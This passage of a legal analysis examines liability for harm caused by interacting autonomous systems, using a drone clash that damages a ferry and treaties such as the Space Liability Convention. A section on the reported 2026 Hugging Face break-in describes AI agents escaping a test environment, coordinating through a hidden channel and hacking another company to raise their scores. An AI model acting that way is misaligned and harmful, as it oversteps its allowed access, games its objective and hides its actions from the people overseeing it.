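Both fleets in the running example belonged to navies, so neither government can say that it merely hosted the operators. The drones met outside any state's territory, so a duty limited to what happens within a state's borders would not cover them. But a state has more power over its navy's drones than over almost anything private companies do at home. Oyarzábal asks the Commission to consider whether due diligence is about territory at all. Control is the better test for drones, as it was for Serbia's influence in Bosnia.

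Some duties apply long before launch. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The reviewing lawyers typically look at what the weapon does, how accurate it is and how the armed forces plan to use it. They might approve B's drones for waters with no civilian traffic but forbid them near a ferry route.

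States also undertake in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. A state must therefore train and equip its own forces so that they can comply. Whether it must also influence other states is disputed. If it must, B could not sell its drones to an ally after learning that they mistake lifeboats for torpedo boats, or at least not without telling the ally and correcting the fault.

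In a 2022 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin consider responsibility across a weapon's life, including its development. On this approach, a state can be responsible for skipping a legal review or building a weapon that its forces could not use lawfully, and nobody has to trace the fault to the sailor who launched it. This usefully corrects debates that consider only what happens once the weapon fires. It is harder to turn into a claim, because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, and another government will rarely learn that a review was poor until somebody has been hurt.

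To rely on Article 36, C would also have to show that the Protocol binds B and that B owed this duty to C. It would then have to show that a proper review would have changed the drones' firing rule, because otherwise the missing review did not cause the damage to the ferry.

### Whether testing a system alone is enough

Suppose B did everything an Article 36 review normally involves. Its drones could tell a warship from a ferry in 99.9 percent of trials, their missiles were accurate, and the lawyers approved self-defence as a purpose. But nobody examined what would happen if the drones met another unmanned fleet.

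B could argue that the review was complete. Article 36 concerns the reviewing state's own use of the weapon, and the official commentary limits the question to the normal use that state expects. Reviewers do not have to imagine every misuse or accident. They also concentrate on the law of armed conflict, whereas the encounter mainly raised a question about starting a fight in peacetime.

A and C can answer the last point from the text. Reviewers must consider "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state, which includes the UN Charter. Read literally, this would require them to ask whether a standing order to return fire could lead the drones to use force unlawfully. Few states seem to conduct their reviews this way. Normal use now includes meeting foreign drones on patrol, because several navies operate them. A review that leaves out these encounters has assessed the weapon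 under outdated conditions.

Even if Article 36 does not require testing how systems interact, due diligence probably does. The duty depends on the risks that a state can anticipate. B could anticipate this one, and reviewing the drones in isolation would not test for it. Deeks's list of checks includes trials against an adversarial system, which B could have run without A's software. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, also requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries", so a navy should be able to run such tests.

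The directive's aim differs somewhat from A's and C's, however. A drone that sinks every opponent has performed excellently against an adaptive adversary, but a test for escalation would have to count a sinking as a failure if the opponent had only fired a warning shot. The testers would need to record how often encounters that began peacefully ended in shooting, as well as how often their own side won.

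No set of trials can cover every situation. If engineers chose ten possible moves by a foreign drone and let each encounter run for six moves, they would have a million sequences to examine, even before varying the number of drones, the weather or the noise. Software can simulate a million encounters, but somebody has to guess how the opponents will behave. A diligent state would therefore also limit what its drones do when they meet something unfamiliar. It could have them withdraw, for example, or keep them away from disputed waters until it knows more.

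Testing alone could be enough for some systems. For example, a gun that can fire only at missiles already diving towards its own ship has few ways to start a fight. The more freely a system moves and the less its crew can do to recall it, the more of the care has to come before launch.

### Updates, recalls and warnings

The duty continues after launch, as it did for Britain with the *Shenandoah*. Suppose that a month before the encounter, one of B's drones had fired at a research vessel's noisy survey equipment and missed. B would then know of a specific danger and should suspend the patrols or change the firing rule. If it did neither, C would have a much stronger case than one based on the original tests. A software update may also call for a new review, because a fleet that has learned different responses is legally not quite the weapon the lawyers approved.

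B might also have had to warn shipping. Naval mines also work by themselves, and the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 requires states at war to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping when they use anchored contact mines. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The convention also prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

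That Convention applies in wartime, but the ICJ has drawn on the ideas behind it in other circumstances. In *Corfu Channel* it based Albania's duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which it considered even more exacting in peace than in war. In *Nicaragua* it held that the United States acted unlawfully when it mined the approaches to Nicaraguan ports without warning ships.

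A patrolling drone differs from a mine because it can move away and is supposed to choose its targets. Navies regularly announce areas where they will fire weapons without saying which ships will be there or why, which weakens the objection B would also make, that a warning would reveal where its fleet was. A notice that armed unmanned vehicles were operating in a stretch of sea would have let the ferry's captain take another route. It might also have helped A, and B could have gone further by announcing that its drones treat any shot in their direction as an attack. A's engineers would certainly have wanted to know this, though no court has said that a state owes a rival such information.

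If both navies had tested, monitored and warned in this way, each would have a strong defence to any claim based on due diligence, even though C's ferry would have suffered the same damage.

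## Liability without fault

C could still recover its $100 million if A and B had agreed in advance to pay for any damage their drones did, however careful they had been. This would be strict liability, or absolute liability if it allowed few or no defences. No treaty now imposes it on states for autonomous weapons or AI agents. States have accepted it for satellites, in a 1972 treaty that also covers collisions between two states' satellites that harm a third state.

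### Paying without having done wrong

Under liability without fault, a state must pay for damage its activity causes, even without the breach that state responsibility requires. The activity stays lawful, so the state may continue it and owes only money. If a satellite falls on a farm, the launching state can go on launching satellites. The farmer's government cannot take countermeasures over the crash, but it could if the launching state then refused to pay, because the refusal would breach the treaty that requires compensation.

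Buchan's approach also does not require intent, but it would classify B's conduct as an unlawful use of force, which is a serious accusation. Under a liability rule, nobody has to decide whether B broke the UN Charter.

In war, compensation has traditionally depended on a violation. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* cites the Hague Convention of 1907 and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which both require a party that violates their rules to pay compensation. C cannot rely on Article 27(b) of the Articles on State Responsibility either, because it leaves compensation open where a state has an excuse but creates no duty to pay. If a court accepted reasonable mistake as an excuse for both A and B, even against C, C would need a treaty that gave it a right to compensation.

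### The Space Liability Convention

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes the "launching State" liable. Article I defines this as any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can therefore have several launching states. If two or more launch it jointly, Article V lets a victim claim full compensation from any of them.

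Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone made a mistake.

Under Article III, which covers damage in space, a state whose satellite hits another state's satellite pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. This difference makes sense because states that put satellites in orbit have chosen the risks of spaceflight, whereas a farmer has not and can do nothing to avoid falling debris.

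Article IV combines the two rules for cases where one state's space object damages another's in space and a third state suffers damage as a result. The first two states are then "jointly and severally liable", so the third can recover its whole loss from either. If the third state's loss occurred on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, liability is absolute. If the loss was to its satellite, the third state must show that at least one of the other two was at fault. The first two states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how far each was at fault.

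Under Article VI, a launching state's only defence is that the claimant, or somebody it represents, caused all or part of the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. The state loses that defence if the damage resulted from activities that violate international law, including the UN Charter.

Under Article XII, compensation must put the victim in the position it would have been in without the damage. Governments present claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If they cannot agree within a further year, either side can require a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

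### Why Article IV suits machines that react to each other

Under a rule like Article IV, C would have to prove only that an encounter between A's and B's machines damaged its ship, not that each state had committed a separate wrong. A and B, which hold the logs and chose to send armed drones to sea, could argue about blame afterwards.

Article IV can also make a state liable even if its machine never touched the victim. If a dead satellite hits a working one and only pieces of the working one fall on a town, both launching states are liable for the damage. In the same way, A could not defeat C's claim by pointing out that its own warning shots hit nothing.

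Fairness also supports this. In *After the Fall*, a study of Canadian claims over a crashed Soviet satellite, Schwartz and Berlin (1982) consider the argument that a harmful activity was reasonable because it served the public interest. They think this argument can work within a community that agrees on what the public interest is. Sovereign states have no such agreement, and no state can be expected to sacrifice its people or territory for another's idea of the general good. B's patrol may have been a reasonable way to defend B, but C got nothing from it.

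But drafters could not simply replace "space object" with "drone". Article IV applies only where one machine damages the other and that damage causes the third state's loss. The missile that hit the ferry had missed A's fleet, so B could argue that the damage to A's drones had nothing to do with the ferry. If A's drones had only jammed B's, and B's had then fired at the ferry, neither fleet would have damaged the other.

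The older Rome Convention of 1952, on damage by foreign aircraft, handles this better because it makes both operators liable to people on the ground if two aircraft collide or interfere with each other in flight. "Interfere" would cover sonar, jamming and warning shots. But the convention caps what operators owe and excludes military aircraft. A treaty on drones would do best to take its condition for liability from the Rome Convention and its division of the cost from Article IV.

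### The ferry under an Article IV rule

Suppose A, B and C had all joined such a treaty, and C proved that a missile from the encounter hit its ferry and caused $100 million in damage. If C chose to claim from A, perhaps because A had more money abroad, A would have to pay the full amount and could then seek a contribution from B.

If a tribunal finds B 70 percent at fault because its drones sank a whole fleet when no life was in danger, A gets back $70 million and bears the other $30 million. If the tribunal cannot determine fault from the evidence, A gets back $50 million.

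| Situation | C receives | A finally bears | B finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV rule, B 70 percent at fault and A 30 percent | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Article IV rule, shares of fault unknown | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Article IV rule, both states careful | $100 million | Probably $50 million | Probably $50 million |
| No such rule, and a court excuses both states' reasonable mistakes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

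In the last row, C bears the whole $100 million. The third row includes "probably" because Article IV provides for an equal split when nobody can establish the extent of each state's fault, which is slightly different from establishing that neither was at fault. An equal split is still the natural reading, since there would be no other basis for dividing the bill.

The equal split also affects what the two navies will disclose. If A's logs would prove that B was 70 percent at fault, A would save $20 million by producing them. B would save the same amount if nobody could find out what happened.

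Under joint liability, a state may still refuse to pay. If B ignores the tribunal, A has to pay the full $100 million. A can reasonably object that this is unfair if its own share of the fault was small, but someone has to bear the risk that B defaults, and A at least took part in the encounter.

A's claim for its sunken drones would follow Article III, so A would have to prove that B was at fault. C's own behaviour would matter less than it does under the general law. If the ferry's captain had carelessly missed a warning to keep clear, Article VI would not reduce C's compensation, because only gross negligence or intent can reduce it.

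### A reactor falls on Canada

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. It re-entered the atmosphere over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet ambassador had told Canadian officials on the day of the crash to expect only insignificant local pollution.

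The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost almost C$14 million. Canada's statement of claim, printed in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), asks for less than half of that:

| | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | C$12,048,239.11 | C$4,414,348.86 |
| April to October 1978 | C$1,921,904.55 | C$1,626,825.84 |
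| Total | C$13,970,143.66 | C$6,041,174.70 |

Schwartz and Berlin explain that Canada did not claim what it would have spent anyway on the staff and equipment it used. It also did not claim interest or the estimated $3 million cost of the help the United States had given.

Canada presented the claim in early 1979. The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980, and on 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement". That was just under half the claim and little more than a fifth of the cost. The agreement mentions neither the Convention nor any legal liability.

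Absolute liability meant that Canada did not have to find out why the satellite failed, which would have been very hard, since Moscow was slow to answer even basic questions about the reactor. But it took Canada three years to get half the money it claimed, and the two states could still argue over what counted as damage. Nobody was hurt, and most of the claim was for finding and removing debris, so Canada had to argue that radioactive fragments lying on its land were "damage to property". C would find it easier to show that a hole in a ship was damage.

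Canada also made the bolder claim that absolute liability for activities with "a high degree of risk" had become a general principle of law, binding even without a treaty. If that were right, C might not need a new treaty. But Canada was arguing its own case, and the Soviet Union settled without accepting the claim. States' behaviour since then also counts against it. Noah Sachs, a law professor, observed in 2008 that governments had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and that few had entered into force. Governments would have had little need to negotiate such treaties if the duty already bound every state.

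The rule can simplify matters before anyone makes a claim. In July 1979, shortly before the space station Skylab fell, NASA's general counsel said there was "no question" that the United States would pay for damage. A claimant would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. The debris fell in the Indian Ocean and the Australian desert, and Australia never made a claim.

### A collision with no answer

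Article III has worked less well. On 10 February 2009 a defunct Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, and a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The crash destroyed both and left around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit, but no binding rule required it to bring the satellite down. The Iridium satellite could have moved out of the way, but its operator had received no collision warning, and one public forecast predicted that the two satellites would miss each other by 584 metres. The Convention does not define fault, and states had not agreed on what a careful operator should do. A Russian rocket had also put Iridium 33 into orbit, so Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites. Neither government brought a claim, and nobody has settled who was to blame.

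If a piece of either satellite had landed on a house in Brazil, Brazil could have recovered its loss from a launching state of either satellite without anyone having to settle who was at fault. That is the main attraction of Article IV for a bystander like C. For A and B, the collision shows that a rule based on fault does little until states agree on how a careful navy behaves. According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, Canada's claim is still the only one a state has formally brought under the Convention, so no tribunal has had to apply Article IV.

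### Nuclear power and hazardous industry

Nuclear power has its own liability treaties, chiefly the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. They make the company or agency that operates the plant liable without proof of fault, not the state as such. Nobody else is liable, so a victim does not have to sue the supplier of a faulty valve. In return, the treaties allow a limit on the operator's total liability and send claims to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened. The operator must have insurance or other funds to cover claims. Since 2022, the revised Paris Convention has required this limit to be at least €700 million per accident.

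These treaties do more than the space convention to ensure that money is available, because victims do not depend on a foreign government's willingness to pay. But they did not help the other countries contaminated by the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The Soviet Union had joined neither treaty and paid those countries nothing. Both treaties also exclude accidents directly due to armed conflict, which is when armed drones are most likely to do harm.

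States once tried to extend this kind of liability to the military. A convention on nuclear-powered ships, adopted in Brussels in 1962, covered warships and made operators absolutely liable for up to 1.5 billion gold francs, then worth about $100 million. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had most of the world's nuclear submarines, would not accept a convention that covered warships, and it never entered into force. Ten years later both governments accepted unlimited liability for their satellites, including military ones. They evidently accepted strict liability in principle, but not for the vessels their defence depended on. Armed drones seem closer to submarines than to satellites in this respect.

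The International Law Commission worked on liability for lawful activities for almost three decades. In 2001 it finished the articles on preventing transboundary harm, and in 2006 it adopted eight principles on who should bear the loss when prevention fails. Under the principles, each state should ensure that victims of hazardous activities get "prompt and adequate compensation". It should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance, and ensure that other funds are available if the insurance runs out. The principles use "should" throughout, and the UN General Assembly commended them to governments but did not turn them into a treaty.

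The Commission wrote its principles with industrial accidents in mind, so they are more useful for the security company whose AI agent shut down a port in B than for naval patrols. A government that followed them would make the company insure against such damage before releasing the agent. But the principles, like the 2001 articles, focus on physical hazards, so they fit even the company's case imperfectly.

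### Proposals for war

Scholars have proposed similar duties for armed conflict, where the liability gap is widest. If civilians die in a lawful attack on a military target, their families have no right to compensation.

*Avoid or compensate?* (Ronen, 2009) examines a duty to compensate all civilians injured in military attacks, including lawful ones. Ronen calls this a "quasi-strict liability rule", because the attacker would pay regardless of fault but would not have committed a wrong. She considers two legal foundations for the duty. The injury could be a breach that the law excuses, or the harmful result of an act that the law never prohibited.

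Ronen is more cautious about strict liability than people who cite her in its support sometimes suggest. She finds the present position morally unsatisfactory, but she notes that money cannot undo a death, so preventing harm is better for civilians than compensating them for it. If a duty to pay led armies to harm fewer people, civilians would gain both safety and compensation. If it made armies less careful, the compensation might not be worth the added danger. She concludes that if the moral case justifies strict liability, the rule and the process for handling claims will still need fine-tuning.

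Autonomous weapons were the starting point for the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*. One of her examples is very close to the ferry: a marine weapon that patrols a set area, attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and sinks a cruise ship. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody has committed a war crime. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, and by "war torts" she means serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state must answer. She would hold states strictly liable for those committed by their autonomous weapons, for three main reasons:

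- Victims will find it almost impossible to prove who was careless in designing, building or using a complex system.
- These weapons are extremely hazardous even when a state takes the utmost care, and only the state can reduce the risk.
- A state that pays for every accident has to consider how often it uses the weapons as well as how carefully.

The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Because it could not avoid liability by blaming a hacker, it would have a reason to improve its security or keep the weapon in port.

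This first version applies only to violations. That matters to C because a missile that misses a lawful target and hits a ferry does not necessarily violate the law of armed conflict. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), a later article with the same title, closes this gap by proposing that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts, whatever weapon they used.

C could still fall outside the scheme. Both versions apply only in armed conflict, and the Red Cross commentary suggests that a clash may not count as armed conflict if both governments disown it as a mistake. C's ferry would then be a peacetime casualty, which a treaty on war torts would not cover. A treaty modelled on Article IV would avoid this problem because liability would depend on what the machines did, whether or not their governments were at war.

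The newest proposal, in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026), is to compensate civilians without establishing liability. It would extend to them a type of scheme that the United States has run since the Second World War for contractors injured by the hazards of war. Such schemes work like workers' compensation, in which an injured employee receives payment without having to show that the employer did anything wrong.

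### Would states agree, and would it help?

The governments that would have to sign such a treaty have the most to lose from it. Crootof replies that states resist blame more than they resist paying. The United States has paid for some damage by its forces abroad under legislation dating back to 1918. It gave civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007, mostly a few thousand dollars at a time. These payments show that governments will pay when they can choose the cases and the amounts, but a treaty would require them to give up that choice.

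The 1951 agreement on the status of NATO forces, which Crootof mentions without going into detail, is a better precedent. If allied troops on duty injure someone in the country where they are stationed and are legally responsible for it, that country pays the victim and the states then share the cost. Where one visiting force alone was responsible, its government pays 75 percent and the host pays 25 percent. If nobody can tell which country's forces did the damage, the states concerned split the cost equally, much as they would under Article IV. The allies also waived most claims for damage to one another's military property. They accepted these terms because they trusted each other and expected to be on both sides of such claims. A and B trust each other much less, but both have ferries, so each could also find itself on either side of a claim.

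Another objection is that a duty to pay puts a price on killing. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* records that critics have attacked proposals for war insurance as "blood money" that lets armies pay to break the law. The criticism has some force where a commander knows that an attack will kill civilians and a budget officer has already budgeted for the compensation. It is much weaker for the ferry, because nobody in B wanted to hit it. A treaty can also prevent states from treating payment as permission to attack. Crootof would leave criminal prosecution in place for people who act wilfully, and a state that paid C would still have to answer any separate charge that it had broken the UN Charter.

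A simple calculation suggests that a state would still be careful if it had to pay regardless of fault, though some people worry that it would not. Suppose trials against an ally's drones would cost B $2 million and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. If B pays for every accident, the trials reduce its expected yearly bill from $5 million to $1 million, so they are worth running even if no court would have required them. B must also decide whether the patrols are worth the remaining $1 million a year. Under a reasonableness test, a careful B would pay nothing for that remaining risk, and ferry companies would bear it.

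If B expects to split every bill equally with the other navy, the trials would save it only $2 million, which is no more than they cost. Equal division is a convenient fallback, but it gives each state less reason to take care than division by fault does, so tribunals should not resort to it too readily.

Governments also differ from companies. The admiral who decides on the trials does not pay the compensation, and a navy that expects a large bill may be tempted to hide an accident in deep water. Liability that covers only autonomous weapons creates another problem. Crootof thinks these weapons may prove more humane than human soldiers. If they do, making them more expensive could push armies back towards weapons that kill more civilians. Her 2022 proposal avoids this by covering all weapons, but it would cost much more.

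That cost is the last serious objection. Donilon and her co-authors write that more than 400,000 civilians died as a direct result of the wars that the United States and its allies fought after the attacks of September 2001. At $250,000 each, the higher of the two rates that the United States set for the victims of Flight 655, compensation for the deaths alone would come to more than $100 billion. Rich states could afford this over twenty years of war, especially as other parties to the fighting caused many of the deaths, but a poor state or a rebel group could not. A treaty could limit the amounts, as the nuclear conventions do, though some victims would then not be fully compensated.

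A rule for compensating bystanders hurt by unmanned weapons in peacetime seems the most realistic place to start, because it would cost far less and would not affect how wars are fought. Its drafters would have to be careful with the word "autonomous". If liability depended on the absence of human approval, a navy could avoid it by having a sailor press a button each time the software recommended firing, even if the sailor had no time to think. The Space Liability Convention has no such loophole, because a launching state pays for the damage its falling satellite causes whether a computer or a controller was steering it.

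## What developers and individual officials can be made to answer for

A treaty like the Space Liability Convention would make A and B pay for the ferry, but it would put no duty on the companies that built their drones. The Articles on State Responsibility, which concern what states owe, don't either, and a drone maker is not a party to the UN Charter or the Geneva Conventions. When a contractor's conduct counts as the state's act, the state is responsible for it under international law, and the company usually is not.

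There are exceptions. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers sue a Canadian mining company, Nevsun Resources, over alleged forced labour, partly on the basis of customary international law. Nevsun settled, so no court decided whether it was liable. Nearly everyone else has to rely on some country's national law:

- Tort claims against a company usually allege negligence.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, in many countries without proof of carelessness.
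- Computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access to computers, and often lets the owner sue as well.
- Contract law generally protects only the parties to a contract. B's navy could sue its supplier over a bad drone, but C's ferry company could not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, but they escaped. A later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking, that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and that about 700 joined the attack to get data that would raise their scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

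As with the drones, the harm came from automated systems reacting to one another, and no person had ordered the attack. But all the agents belonged to one company, so nobody had to work out which developer to hold responsible.

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. Its head, Clement Delangue, said that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but that his own would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September instead. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out its reasoning:

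1. California's computer-crime statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST says OpenAI did this through its agents.
2. OpenAI cannot reply that the agents acted alone, because a California law in force since January bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm".
3. The break-in was therefore also an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which a private group can enforce if the practice injured it.
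4. It injured LASST, whose staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident.

The last step looks weak, but California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to fighting an insurer's policy. LASST is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access, including by OpenAI's agents, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

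California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

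Public nuisance fits the state's case because it doesn't require that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint knowing it was dangerous, and three of those companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker because nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's position is worse than the opioid maker's in one way, since the agents escaped from its own tests, which is closer to the traditional nuisance of something harmful escaping from a neighbour's land.

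OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) partly supports the first point, noting that Anthropic disclosed within weeks that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. But in American law, showing that others have the same failing is a weak defence. In 1932 an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for not equipping them with working radios, although most tugs had none.

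No judge appears to have decided either case by early December 2026. Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face.

### Whether a company can hack by accident

The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would clearly have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex when an agent does it.

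Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* disagrees, arguing that OpenAI's announcement seems to contain every element of the offence. But it does not address the disputed element, which is whether OpenAI's staff acted "knowingly". Just Security explains that under US criminal law, this requires a person to be aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, though not that it is illegal. OpenAI's staff knew that their agents were attacking test targets, but this does not show that they knew the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

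LASST says that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The claim about the agents is more novel. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites reasoning in which some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". A court would have to treat that reasoning as the company's own state of mind. The standard American restatement of agency law weighs against this, because it classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense.

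Willful blindness is a more familiar idea, but hard to prove. The US Supreme Court said in 2011 that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it, so carelessness is not enough. The complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the break-in began. LASST has a real argument if staff understood by then that agents had been getting out, but if they thought the problem was an ordinary software fault, they were negligent at most.

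California's new law removes only one defense. A claimant still has to prove knowledge where a statute requires it, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Intent is easier to establish when a company designed its agent to do the act in question. In March 2026, as Wu recounts, a federal court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop. The judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated federal and California hacking laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. Perplexity appealed. The security company whose agent closed a port in B would be in a similar position if it had built the agent to shut down other people's servers.

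A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The port's operator could argue in A's courts that a reasonable company would have tested the agent or limited what it could do. The operator would probably win compensation for a crane that the shutdown damaged. Compensation for lost business is less certain, since many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss.

### Suppliers who followed the navy's instructions

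A weapons manufacturer has defences that OpenAI lacks. Suppose B's fleet belonged to the US Navy, and the ferry company sued the American builder in the United States. The builder would rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) recounts, a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that state law must give way if three conditions hold:

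- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about the dangers they entailed.

B's builder easily meets the second condition, since every drone worked as designed. Whether it meets the first depends on who chose the rule for returning fire. If the Navy ordered drones that answer every shot with missiles, the builder is in the same position as the helicopter maker. If the Navy asked only for drones that could defend themselves, and the company trained them to decide when to fire, the builder is closer to the air conditioner supplier in another *Boyle* example. That supplier's contract specifies only the cooling capacity, so the supplier remains liable for leaving out a safety feature.

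The defence may therefore protect makers of trained systems less well than it protects makers of hatches, because a specification rarely determines how a trained system will behave in each encounter. A court could still decide that the Navy approved the behaviour when it tested and accepted the fleet.

The warning condition in *Boyle* is also flawed, because it required suppliers to disclose only dangers that they knew about and the government did not. A builder that never tests its drones against another unmanned fleet therefore has no duty to disclose the dangers such tests would reveal.

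In wartime, a supplier may also invoke the combatant activities exception. It preserves the US government's immunity from claims arising from the military's combat activities, and some courts have extended it to contractors. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the *Vincennes*. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, reasoning that forces in combat owe no duty of care to those they fire on, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly.

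The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Hencely* on 22 April 2026. A Taliban operative worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. He built a bomb there with tools he did not need for his job. His attack in 2016 killed five people and permanently injured Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision, but lower courts blocked Hencely's claim because it arose from combat activities.

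The Court let the claim go ahead by six votes to three. It held that a contractor has no such protection for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Justice Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would blame the military for letting the bomber onto the base, so a jury might judge wartime decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

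The ruling would help C's ferry company most if a contractor operating B's fleet had broken the Navy's orders, for example by patrolling in a shipping lane. It also makes the reasoning in the Flight 655 case harder to defend, but *Boyle* can still protect builders that delivered what the Navy specified. In any case, the exception applies only "during time of war", and B's drones were on a peacetime patrol.

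### When the state is immune and the builder is not

The ferry company could try to sue B itself, but foreign state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims about another country's military operations. In June 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft bombed the *Hercules*, a neutral oil tanker, in international waters about 600 nautical miles off Argentina. Its owner had to scuttle it with an unexploded bomb on board. The owner and the company that had chartered the ship, both Liberian, sued Argentina in New York, and the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that Argentina was immune.

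Private suppliers do not automatically share that immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued over attacks on about 1,400 users, but an American appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. NSO had deliberately targeted WhatsApp's servers, so intent was not the obstacle it is for OpenAI.

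Immunity and the contractor defence can leave a bystander with no one to sue. If B's navy specified the firing rule, the builder can blame the navy, and the navy cannot be sued in C's courts. This gap does not depend on how autonomous the drones are. Immunity also blocked the claim by the owner of the *Hercules*, which human pilots had bombed.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act would not help. It excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would cover a civilian version of the same navigation software, but it mainly sets safety rules for regulators to enforce and gives victims no claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

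The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more useful. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, and has no military exclusion. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive has no close equivalent of *Boyle*. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a navy's contract would probably not count as a legal requirement.

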